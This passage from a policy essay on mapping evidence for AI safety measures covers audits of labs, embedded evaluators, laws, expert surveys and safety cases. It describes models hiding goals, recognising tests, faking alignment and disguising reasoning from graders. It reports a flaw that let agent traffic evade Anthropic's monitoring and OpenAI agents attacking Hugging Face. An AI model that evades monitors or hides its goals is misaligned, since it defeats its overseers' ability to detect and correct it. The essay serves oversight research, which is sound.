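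Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide halt to the race towards it. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the book's website, argues that a plan to prevent this is "no plan at all" if Sam Altman of OpenAI or the head of Google can stop it by refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that lab heads could keep their promises. If Altman tried to close OpenAI, they write, its backers might well replace him, and if he succeeded, another company would carry on.

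They add that the executives of top AI companies do not seem honest enough to make deals with. They base this on public reports and private dealings, which a reader can't check, and say they would like to be wrong. The argument that a company should not be able to block limits on itself is stronger, because it would hold even if every executive were honest. For a halt, they would rather consult people who know about making chips, building data centres and monitoring foreign compliance, along with independent scientists and business leaders who have no stake.

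The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The Singapore document covers technical research and excludes policy, while Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a political decision. They encourage newcomers to read the labs' public arguments, even though they think poorly of those arguments. Malo Bourgon, a colleague of both men at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contributed to the Singapore document.

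Labs can therefore provide evidence without having a vote. If the map covers a halt, labs can supply facts about how much computing power a training run needs or what stopping one would cost, while people outside the labs grade the halt. People still disagree about whether anyone can get those facts without bargaining for them. METR's questionnaire is a hopeful sign, but labs control what they reveal in a questionnaire, and checking their answers requires access that they do negotiate over.

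### Audits with confidential access

Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outsiders use confidential information to check a lab's safety and security claims. These audits would cover the whole company, because a favorable report on one model can mislead. The lab may run a riskier model internally, or change the filters and tools around the audited model a week later. An alignment audit of a single model would be one part of a company-wide audit.

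The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how much the auditors still have to trust the company. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Access and duration | Cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
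| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to a model's internals, safety records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

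In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

For the running example, level 1 is too low. The threat model describes a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, and auditors at level 1 mostly send the model questions and read its replies. Level 2 is the first at which they would use the model's internals to look for hidden behaviour. But the levels are about deception by the company. Even at level 3, the auditors might be working with alignment techniques with unknown weaknesses, so a high level does not guarantee that a clever model has not fooled them. The map should record the level of each audit next to its grade.

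Brundage and colleagues also set rules for the auditors. A lead auditor may hold no direct shares in the company, and everyone else involved must disclose theirs. Fees must not depend on the findings, and people who move between auditors and labs should observe a cooling-off period. Audit firms should avoid relying on one client for much of their income. In financial auditing, the limit is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but the limit for AI might have to be higher because there are so few frontier labs.

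These rules don't solve the main problem, which is that an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few big clients. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. The money could come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which works best and do not choose between them.

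Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from the proposal. Four of the paper's authors also co-wrote the one by Charnock and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded assessment puts outside evaluators in a lab's offices with roughly the access of an employee. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group argues that tests of a finished model come too late to prevent harm inside the lab. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. (Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

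The best evidence comes from METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's traffic a different label and let it escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot shows that an insider can find faults that a questionnaire would miss, but it covered only part of one company's monitoring. METR later worked at OpenAI for six days after the attack on Hugging Face, under terms that let OpenAI redact almost any non-public information.

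Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would control the text, and the lab could remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely unwelcome. Serious concerns that the lab does not resolve would go to its board, and eventually to a government body. METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears to have had no formal process of this kind.

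In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Their approaches have since diverged.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but it still has an interest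 in protecting its joint business with Anthropic.

The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much better. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, describes three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, and six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

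Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, and he offers no data on how many people would be enough. The American nuclear regulator stations as few as two resident inspectors at a plant, though a plant changes far more slowly than an AI lab. The organisers of a map could ask METR which areas its team had no time to examine.

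OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise:

- Apollo has six people there for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo establishes it independently.
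- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators. He also quotes three safety researchers, whom OpenAI recently fired, who see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. They may have a grievance, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation and knew how the company dealt with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised it. OpenAI replies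 in effect that no standard for such assessments exists yet and that it has to balance access against security. The agreements are also first pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a broader one in early 2027.

### What the law can compel

Both companies' pledges are voluntary, so either company could withdraw at any time. The accord that they and other companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. It promises independent external auditors or evaluators. Some laws go further than these commitments.

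Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. One requirement is to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find that a company complies fully even though its safety measures do not work. California's SB 53 has developers send the state's emergency office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, without an outsider checking them.

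As proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. A register would make bad auditors easier to trace, but it would not give auditors access to the labs.

The European Union has the strongest powers. The code of practice that accompanies its AI Act asks companies to use qualified independent evaluators, but signing the code is voluntary. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including source code, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers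 are limited in practice because, as Brundage and colleagues note, most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people with the necessary skills.

### Testing each route for capture

An assessor is captured when the company it examines can influence the verdict. The organisers can test for this by asking who picks the assessor, who pays, who can end the work and who can stop publication. The table is based on the assumption that a lab can end any arrangement it entered voluntarily.

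| Route | Picks | Pays | Can end the work | Can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed audit, levels 1 and 2 | Lab | Usually the lab | Lab | Lab, except for a public summary |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic | Nobody; Anthropic can request some cuts |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic |
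| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Nobody; OpenAI can request some cuts |
| Illinois audit | Lab | Lab | Lab | Unclear |
| EU evaluation | Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission |

The lab picks the assessor on every route except the EU's evaluations, and can probably dismiss it. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. Even an evaluator that can publish freely has a reason to be lenient if it may lose access afterwards. On the EU's route, a government may instead want a lenient verdict on a company it hopes to attract, or a harsh one on a foreign rival.

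These arrangements also complicate the evidence grades. Grade 4 requires a team that passes the map's conflict-of-interest rules, and under those rules special access to models is a reason for recusal. Read strictly, they would prevent any team with deep access from confirming anything. The organisers can solve this by separating the role of grading evidence from the role of producing it. METR's staff should not grade the entry on audits, but a controlled test they run inside Anthropic could count towards a 4 if Anthropic did not pay for it, could not stop publication and did not choose which results METR saw. Accenture's work would stay at 3 or below, because Anthropic pays for it. If a lab ends an evaluator's access soon after a critical report, the organisers should record the date in every entry that relies on that evaluator and ask the lab for its reasons in the next round of questions.

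## Collecting expert judgements and reporting disagreement

After the labs have answered, many entries on the map will still have no data. Nobody can yet measure how well an alignment audit would work on an ASI, or how often a certificate law would prevent a disaster that has never happened. In other cases an experiment is possible, but a government must decide before it can finish. In both situations the organisers have to ask experts for their judgement. An expert's belief that audits work is only an argument, even if many colleagues share it, so it should never raise a claim above grade 1. The map should show such judgements in a separate field next to the grade.

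### Surveys, Delphi and Cooke's method

The simplest method is a one-round survey, in which the organisers send the same questions to a list of experts and publish the spread of answers. This is quick, but experts who understood a question differently never find out, and readers seldom learn why the experts disagreed.

The Delphi method adds feedback:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
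2. The organisers send everybody the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert revises the answers or keeps them.
4. The organisers repeat the exchange, usually once or twice more.

Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a prominent expert, and the written reasons help reveal misunderstandings. Two experts may seem to disagree only because they have different audits in mind. One might give audits a 20% chance of finding a hidden goal because she assumes examiners can only chat with the model, while another says 70% because he assumes they can inspect its internals. But answers can also converge because people get tired of defending an unpopular view or because dissenters drop out, so the organisers should publish the first-round answers next to the final ones.

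Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of human panels, counts such weighting among the standard tools in high-stakes fields. It works like this:

1. The organisers write "seed" questions to which they know the answers and the experts do not.
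2. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance.
3. The organisers count how often the truth fell into each of the four resulting intervals. For a well-calibrated expert the expected shares *p* are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the actual shares are *s*, the mismatch is *I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*).
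4. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *n* questions, the organisers get it by comparing 2*nI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
5. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can win by answering "between zero and a billion".
6. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The organisers use these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

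The method penalises overconfidence heavily. With 20 seed questions, the truth should fall outside an expert's range about twice. An expert who has one miss at each end, and nine answers on either side of her middle number, gets a calibration score of 1. With three misses at each end and the rest evenly divided, the score is about 0.10. With five at each end it is about 0.0001, which no realistic gain in information can offset.

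Good seed questions are hard to find. For audits, the organisers could use finished but unpublished experiments in which researchers planted goals in a model, and ask the experts how many of those goals the examiners found. This would identify people who understand audits of today's models. Nobody can write a seed question about ASI, so the organisers could not check whether the same people are right about it.

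### What experts have said about safety measures

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known survey of safety measures, from the spring of 2023. Of the 92 experts invited from labs, universities and civil society, 51 responded. They rated 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and only 4.5% of ratings expressed disagreement. Support reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming and third-party audits of models.

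Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to the high agreement. They consider such wording useful for finding common ground, but it is much less useful for a map. The median respondent took 11 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer, which is enough time to approve of audits but not to consider which kind would work. The map's audit entry covers only audits done before internal use, and respondents agreed much less strongly with treating internal deployment like external deployment (1.0) than with third-party audits (1.8).

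Lab staff did answer differently overall, and in an unexpected direction. Their average rating was 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The paper reports the gap as statistically significant, but the test looks unsound. It uses the Mann–Whitney *U*, which cannot exceed 325 with 25 lab respondents and 13 academics (25 × 13). The reported value is 325,295, so the test evidently treated each rating as if it came from a different person, which makes the gap look more certain than it is.

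No statement showed a significant difference between sectors, but lab staff were less keen than others on pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9), and less keen than academics on notifying a government before deployment (0.5 against 1.5). Both steps would restrict a lab more than most items on the list. With so few respondents, these gaps may be due to chance, but a new survey should publish results by employer so that readers can check for them.

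Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether measures would reduce risk, which is closer to what a map needs. They invited 303 experts, and 76 took part. Of the 27 measures in the survey, three stood out: sharing incident reports and security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 60% of respondents agreed that each would be effective in all four risk areas, which ranged from attacks on infrastructure to discrimination, and over 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

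The main reservation is that these ratings presuppose good execution and a competent regulator. An expert could consistently rate audits as effective on those terms and think that the audits labs actually buy are worthless. (The lead author worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules.)

The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three Delphi rounds held between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030.

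They did this twice, once for business as usual and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it was still above 10% for five. The average probability for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyberattacks, fell from 21.5% to 12%, and for misalignment it fell by eight percentage points, to 9%.

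Saeri and colleagues never told the experts which safety measures to imagine, so these drops should not be read as estimates of how well such measures work. One expert may have pictured mandatory audits and another a voluntary code. The researchers acknowledge this, state that they did not ask which mitigations would work, and propose a separate Delphi study to find out. The experts reached consensus on dangers and on who should act, placing the main responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

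In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The second estimate dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also had safeguards against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

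So the experts expected the two measures together to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. This is a forecast, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from each measure. But the format is right, because the question specifies the measures, the capability and the harm, and the answer is a number that people can dispute. The same format would suit audits, with a question such as "If a model can recognise tests as well as its examiners can design them, what is the chance that an audit finds a hidden goal?"

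### Why a large majority proves little

The organisers need to ask experts how likely a measure is to succeed, as well as whether they approve of it, because agreement that labs should do something is not evidence that it works. An expert may want every lab to commission an audit, because the expense is small compared with the harm of a disaster, while expecting audits to miss most hidden goals.

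Respondents also select themselves. In the 2023 survey, 41 of the 92 people invited did not respond. Even if all of them had opposed third-party audits, about 54% of the invited group would have been in favour, so non-response alone can't explain the majority support. The invitation list is a bigger problem, because the researchers chose people they considered leading experts in AGI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps studying AI safety makes people worry, or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to study it. In both cases, a panel of specialists will be more worried than the profession as a whole. That could bias the panel for or against safety measures, since someone who fears ASI may welcome any safeguard or may believe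 that none will work.

Experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then *n* experts are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 76 experts are worth fewer than five. Inviting a thousand more would barely help, because the formula never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is five here. The organisers would gain more from adding a few people trained in other fields, such as the aircraft engineers and statisticians they already need as graders.

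The surveys also involve some of the same people. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both the 2023 survey and the one by Uuk and colleagues. Stephen Casper and Marta Ziosi, whose other work a map would cite, co-wrote the MIT Delphi study, and many of its co-authors also sat on its panel. This overlap is fine in a small field, but it means that agreement between the surveys is not independent confirmation.

Wording can also change a result. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, acknowledge that their 98 statements on where to set limits for AI may have suggested to respondents that such limits were desirable. Results can also be misreported. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an error in the institute's repeated survey of its panel (LEAP). The institute asked what percentage of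 panellists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", then reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" is predicting that most will not. The institute revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. An outsider could find the mistake because the exact question was public.

### How accurate the experts have been

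AI experts' forecasts have often proved wrong when checked against events, though not always in the same direction. Experts have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on benchmarks. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that its median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress. In the biosecurity study, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

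Experts made the opposite mistake about a laboratory trial, overestimating how well novices would do with language models. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to spend eight weeks on biology tasks with either internet access only or internet access and language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three core tasks, but 5.2% did, slightly fewer than the 6.6% of those with internet access only. Virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. These groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking is tentative, but it gives some support to Cooke's idea that organisers should measure experts' accuracy instead of inferring it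 from their CVs.

The trial also shows how much a final estimate can depend on the forecasters' accuracy. The median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% across all 77 forecasters and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results best. This difference is noticeable but much smaller than the range within the whole group, where the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%.

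The errors in these forecasts suggest tying questions to capabilities instead of dates. An expert who thinks audits will work "until 2035" may correctly identify the capability that would defeat them but misjudge when it will arrive. None of the forecasts was about alignment audits, so it would be wrong to use them to correct experts' estimates of audits by a fixed factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives 2050 as the panel's median date for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. Given the panel's record on benchmarks, the 2050 figure is not a good reason to postpone work on the map's AGI entries.

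### When the experts split

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that an alignment audit would find a hidden goal in an AGI. Five say 10% and five say 80%. The mean and median are both 45%, but none of the experts believes anything close to that. Both would also be 45% if all ten experts had agreed on that estimate.

The organisers need to find the assumption behind the disagreement, which they can do by breaking the question into parts. In this invented example, they ask experts how likely the model is to be able to hide its goal from examiners, and how likely the audit is to succeed if it can and if it cannot.

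| Question | Five sceptics | Five optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model hide its goal? | 94% | 12% |
| Would the audit succeed if it can? | 5% | 5% |
| Would the audit succeed if it cannot? | 90% | 90% |
| Overall chance of success | 10% | 80% |

The sceptics' total is 0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 90%, or about 10%, and the optimists' is 0.12 × 5% + 0.88 × 90%, or about 80%. The two groups agree about audits but disagree about models, so an experiment on how well models hide their goals could bring their estimates closer together. Another round of polling probably would not.

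A regulator who considers both groups equally likely to be right can still use 45% to make a single decision. But she should know that better evidence would probably move the figure far up or down, which might be a good reason to delay a release.

Real panels may divide in a similar way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises Field's finding that AI experts fall into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Opinion on other panels is spread more evenly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A map should therefore publish every answer, with the expert's range where there is one, and describe groups only where the answers form them.

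Evidence will not settle every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disputes about facts, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disputes about values, such as who should be held responsible for it. Whether an audit would find a hidden goal is a question of fact, but an audit specialist has no more authority than anyone else on how many missed goals society should tolerate, which is a question of values. The map should report answers to the two kinds of question separately.

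### Confidence words and minority statements

The IPCC has the most developed vocabulary for reporting expert judgement. Under its guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement on it as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence. Where authors can estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings: "likely" means at least 66%, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

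Rating evidence and agreement separately works well for AI safety. Most experts would agree that labs should commission third-party audits, but the evidence that audits find hidden goals is limited. A single rating of "medium confidence" would obscure that difference. The probability words are riskier. In the invented panel, five experts think success is "very unlikely" and five think it is "likely", but their average becomes "about as likely as not". The map should print the numbers next to these words.

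"Low agreement" also leaves out who disagrees and why. The conclusion of the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also notes "significant disagreement" about whether current safeguards are appropriate or sufficient without setting out the opposing positions. The survey of thresholds by Schuett, Choi and colleagues is more helpful because it separates points of agreement, such as that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone, from points of division, such as how much weight to give the computing power used in training.

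Minority statements report disagreement more fully because the dissenters write them. When the US commission on the 2008 financial crisis reported in 2011, six of its ten members endorsed the main text and the other four published two dissents with different accounts of the causes. Readers could see that the split followed party lines and judge both sides' arguments. The UN panel's method of writing down what everyone could accept would have left out much of that dispute.

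A map could let any two experts publish a signed statement of up to 300 words beside an entry, with their declared interests and the number of colleagues who share their view. Without that number, two statements of equal length can make a nine-to-one split look even. The Delphi rounds would stay anonymous, so experts could change their minds privately before deciding whether to publish a dissent. Each statement should name the assumption the signatories reject and the result that would change their minds. If the majority names the same result, the testers know which experiment to run first.

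## Testing the argument for a measure, alone and in combination

Before testers run an experiment on a measure, they should write down why they expect it to make a system safe. Engineers call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts with a claim, such as "this model has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year". It then lists the sub-claims that together imply the claim, the evidence for each sub-claim, and the untested assumptions. An audit that found no problems would be only one piece of the evidence.

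Six British industries use safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI catastrophes. They ask a developer to take six steps:

1. Define the whole system, including the models, the software around them and the people who review outputs, and specify where it will operate.
2. Replace "won't cause a catastrophe" with particular outcomes to rule out, such as the model copying itself off the lab's servers.
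3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the system into parts that are small enough to analyse.
5. Show that no part is likely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The 0.1% limit is their example. They want lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation. They also want each case to cover a fixed period, and they want auditors to be able to revoke approval before it ends. Users may find new ways around the safeguards, and a model may learn dangerous skills while in use.

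### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues explain the main types of argument with a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Type | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer has to show | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The model cannot do what a catastrophe would require, even without restrictions | The model hides its abilities, or users find ways to extend them |
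| Control | The robber is in jail | Neither the model nor its users can get round the restrictions | There is a way round that the testers did not think of |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The model behaves well in tests and will continue to after release | The model behaves differently in new situations, or is only pretending |
| Deference | The head of the security company vouches for it | AI advisers are honest and judge at least as well as people | The advisers are wrong or dishonest |

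To test an inability argument, outside attackers (a "red team") first list ways the model could cause a catastrophe, then design safe substitute tasks. If the danger is a model that supports itself by earning money online, the task might be to open an account on a freelance work website. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the task to bring out any hidden ability, and checks that the model still fails by a wide margin.

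In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought that current models were "utterly incapable" of causing the outcomes they had in mind. That assumption is no longer safe for hacking, because OpenAI's *Safety Systems* describes GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capabilities as critical. Control arguments are also weaker. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxes (isolated computer environments) alone to contain very capable models.

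So developers increasingly need trustworthiness arguments. An alignment audit provides evidence for one of these, in which the developer argues that the model would cause a catastrophe only if it were faking good behaviour while it waited for an opportunity, and that it is not faking. Clymer and colleagues warn that a convincing version of this argument will probably require fundamental research advances. They rated 16 arguments of all types on practicality, strength and how well they would apply to much more powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

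### Safety cases since 2024

Most of the early work was sketches. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the methodology as early-stage. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did not expect its own sketches from that year to justify much confidence, because the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. Anthropic sketched cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, fail tests on purpose or undermine monitoring. An alignment audit matters most for models of this kind.

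On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases on training runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The guidelines have three parts:

- **Alignment training:** Developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat. They should track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block progress.
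- **Containment:** Developers should use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandboxes, then close any gaps.
- **Monitoring:** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter. They should hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders, since a model that is graded on its reasoning may learn to disguise it.

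Even when a developer follows all this advice, a regulator would still need an argument showing how much risk remains. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the plan would be enough but thinks fully carrying it out would be a huge improvement.

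OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so people within one organisation both write the safety cases and judge them.

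The outside assessors at OpenAI could help with this. As thezvi reports, Apollo Research will test four claims there:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would be detectable if they did.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, the absence of known attempts is much less reassuring. Apollo should therefore test the fourth claim first, or at least publish its result next to the others.

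OpenAI has since proposed requiring all companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the proposed yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare across labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new safety case, unless the other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity detected the change.

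### A safety case for the alignment audit

For the running example, the claim might be: "In the 12 months after release, there is less than a 0.1% chance that this model causes a catastrophe by pursuing a hidden goal." The argument has four sub-claims. The last column of the table gives a defeater for each, meaning a fact that would invalidate that step.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
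|---|---|---|---|
| The examiners would find a hidden goal if there were one | Tests with planted goals | Natural hidden goals resemble planted ones | The model recognises tests and behaves well in them |
| The examiners found none | The audit report | The report is complete | They saw a warning sign and explained it away |
| The released model is the one they examined | Version records | Small changes do not matter | The lab retrained the model after the audit |
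| The model will not acquire such a goal after release | Monitoring of the model in use | Real tasks resemble the test tasks | Long tasks lead to behaviour that never appears in short tests |

A numerical example shows how much the audit must achieve to support the first sub-claim. Suppose 5% of models like this one have a hidden goal, and the examiners find 90% of such goals without raising false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have a hidden goal and the examiners catch 45. The other 955 models pass, including five with a hidden goal, or about 0.5% of those that pass. If every hidden goal led to a catastrophe, the risk would be five times the limit. To meet the limit, the examiners would have to find a little over 98% of hidden goals. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, they would have to find more than 150 planted goals without missing any.

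But if only one hidden goal in ten led to a catastrophe, the 90% audit would be good enough. Whether an audit is good enough therefore depends on how common hidden goals are and how often they lead to catastrophe, as well as on its detection rate. Nobody has measured the first two, so a lab that publishes only the detection rate hasn't shown that its audit is good enough.

### Listing defeaters

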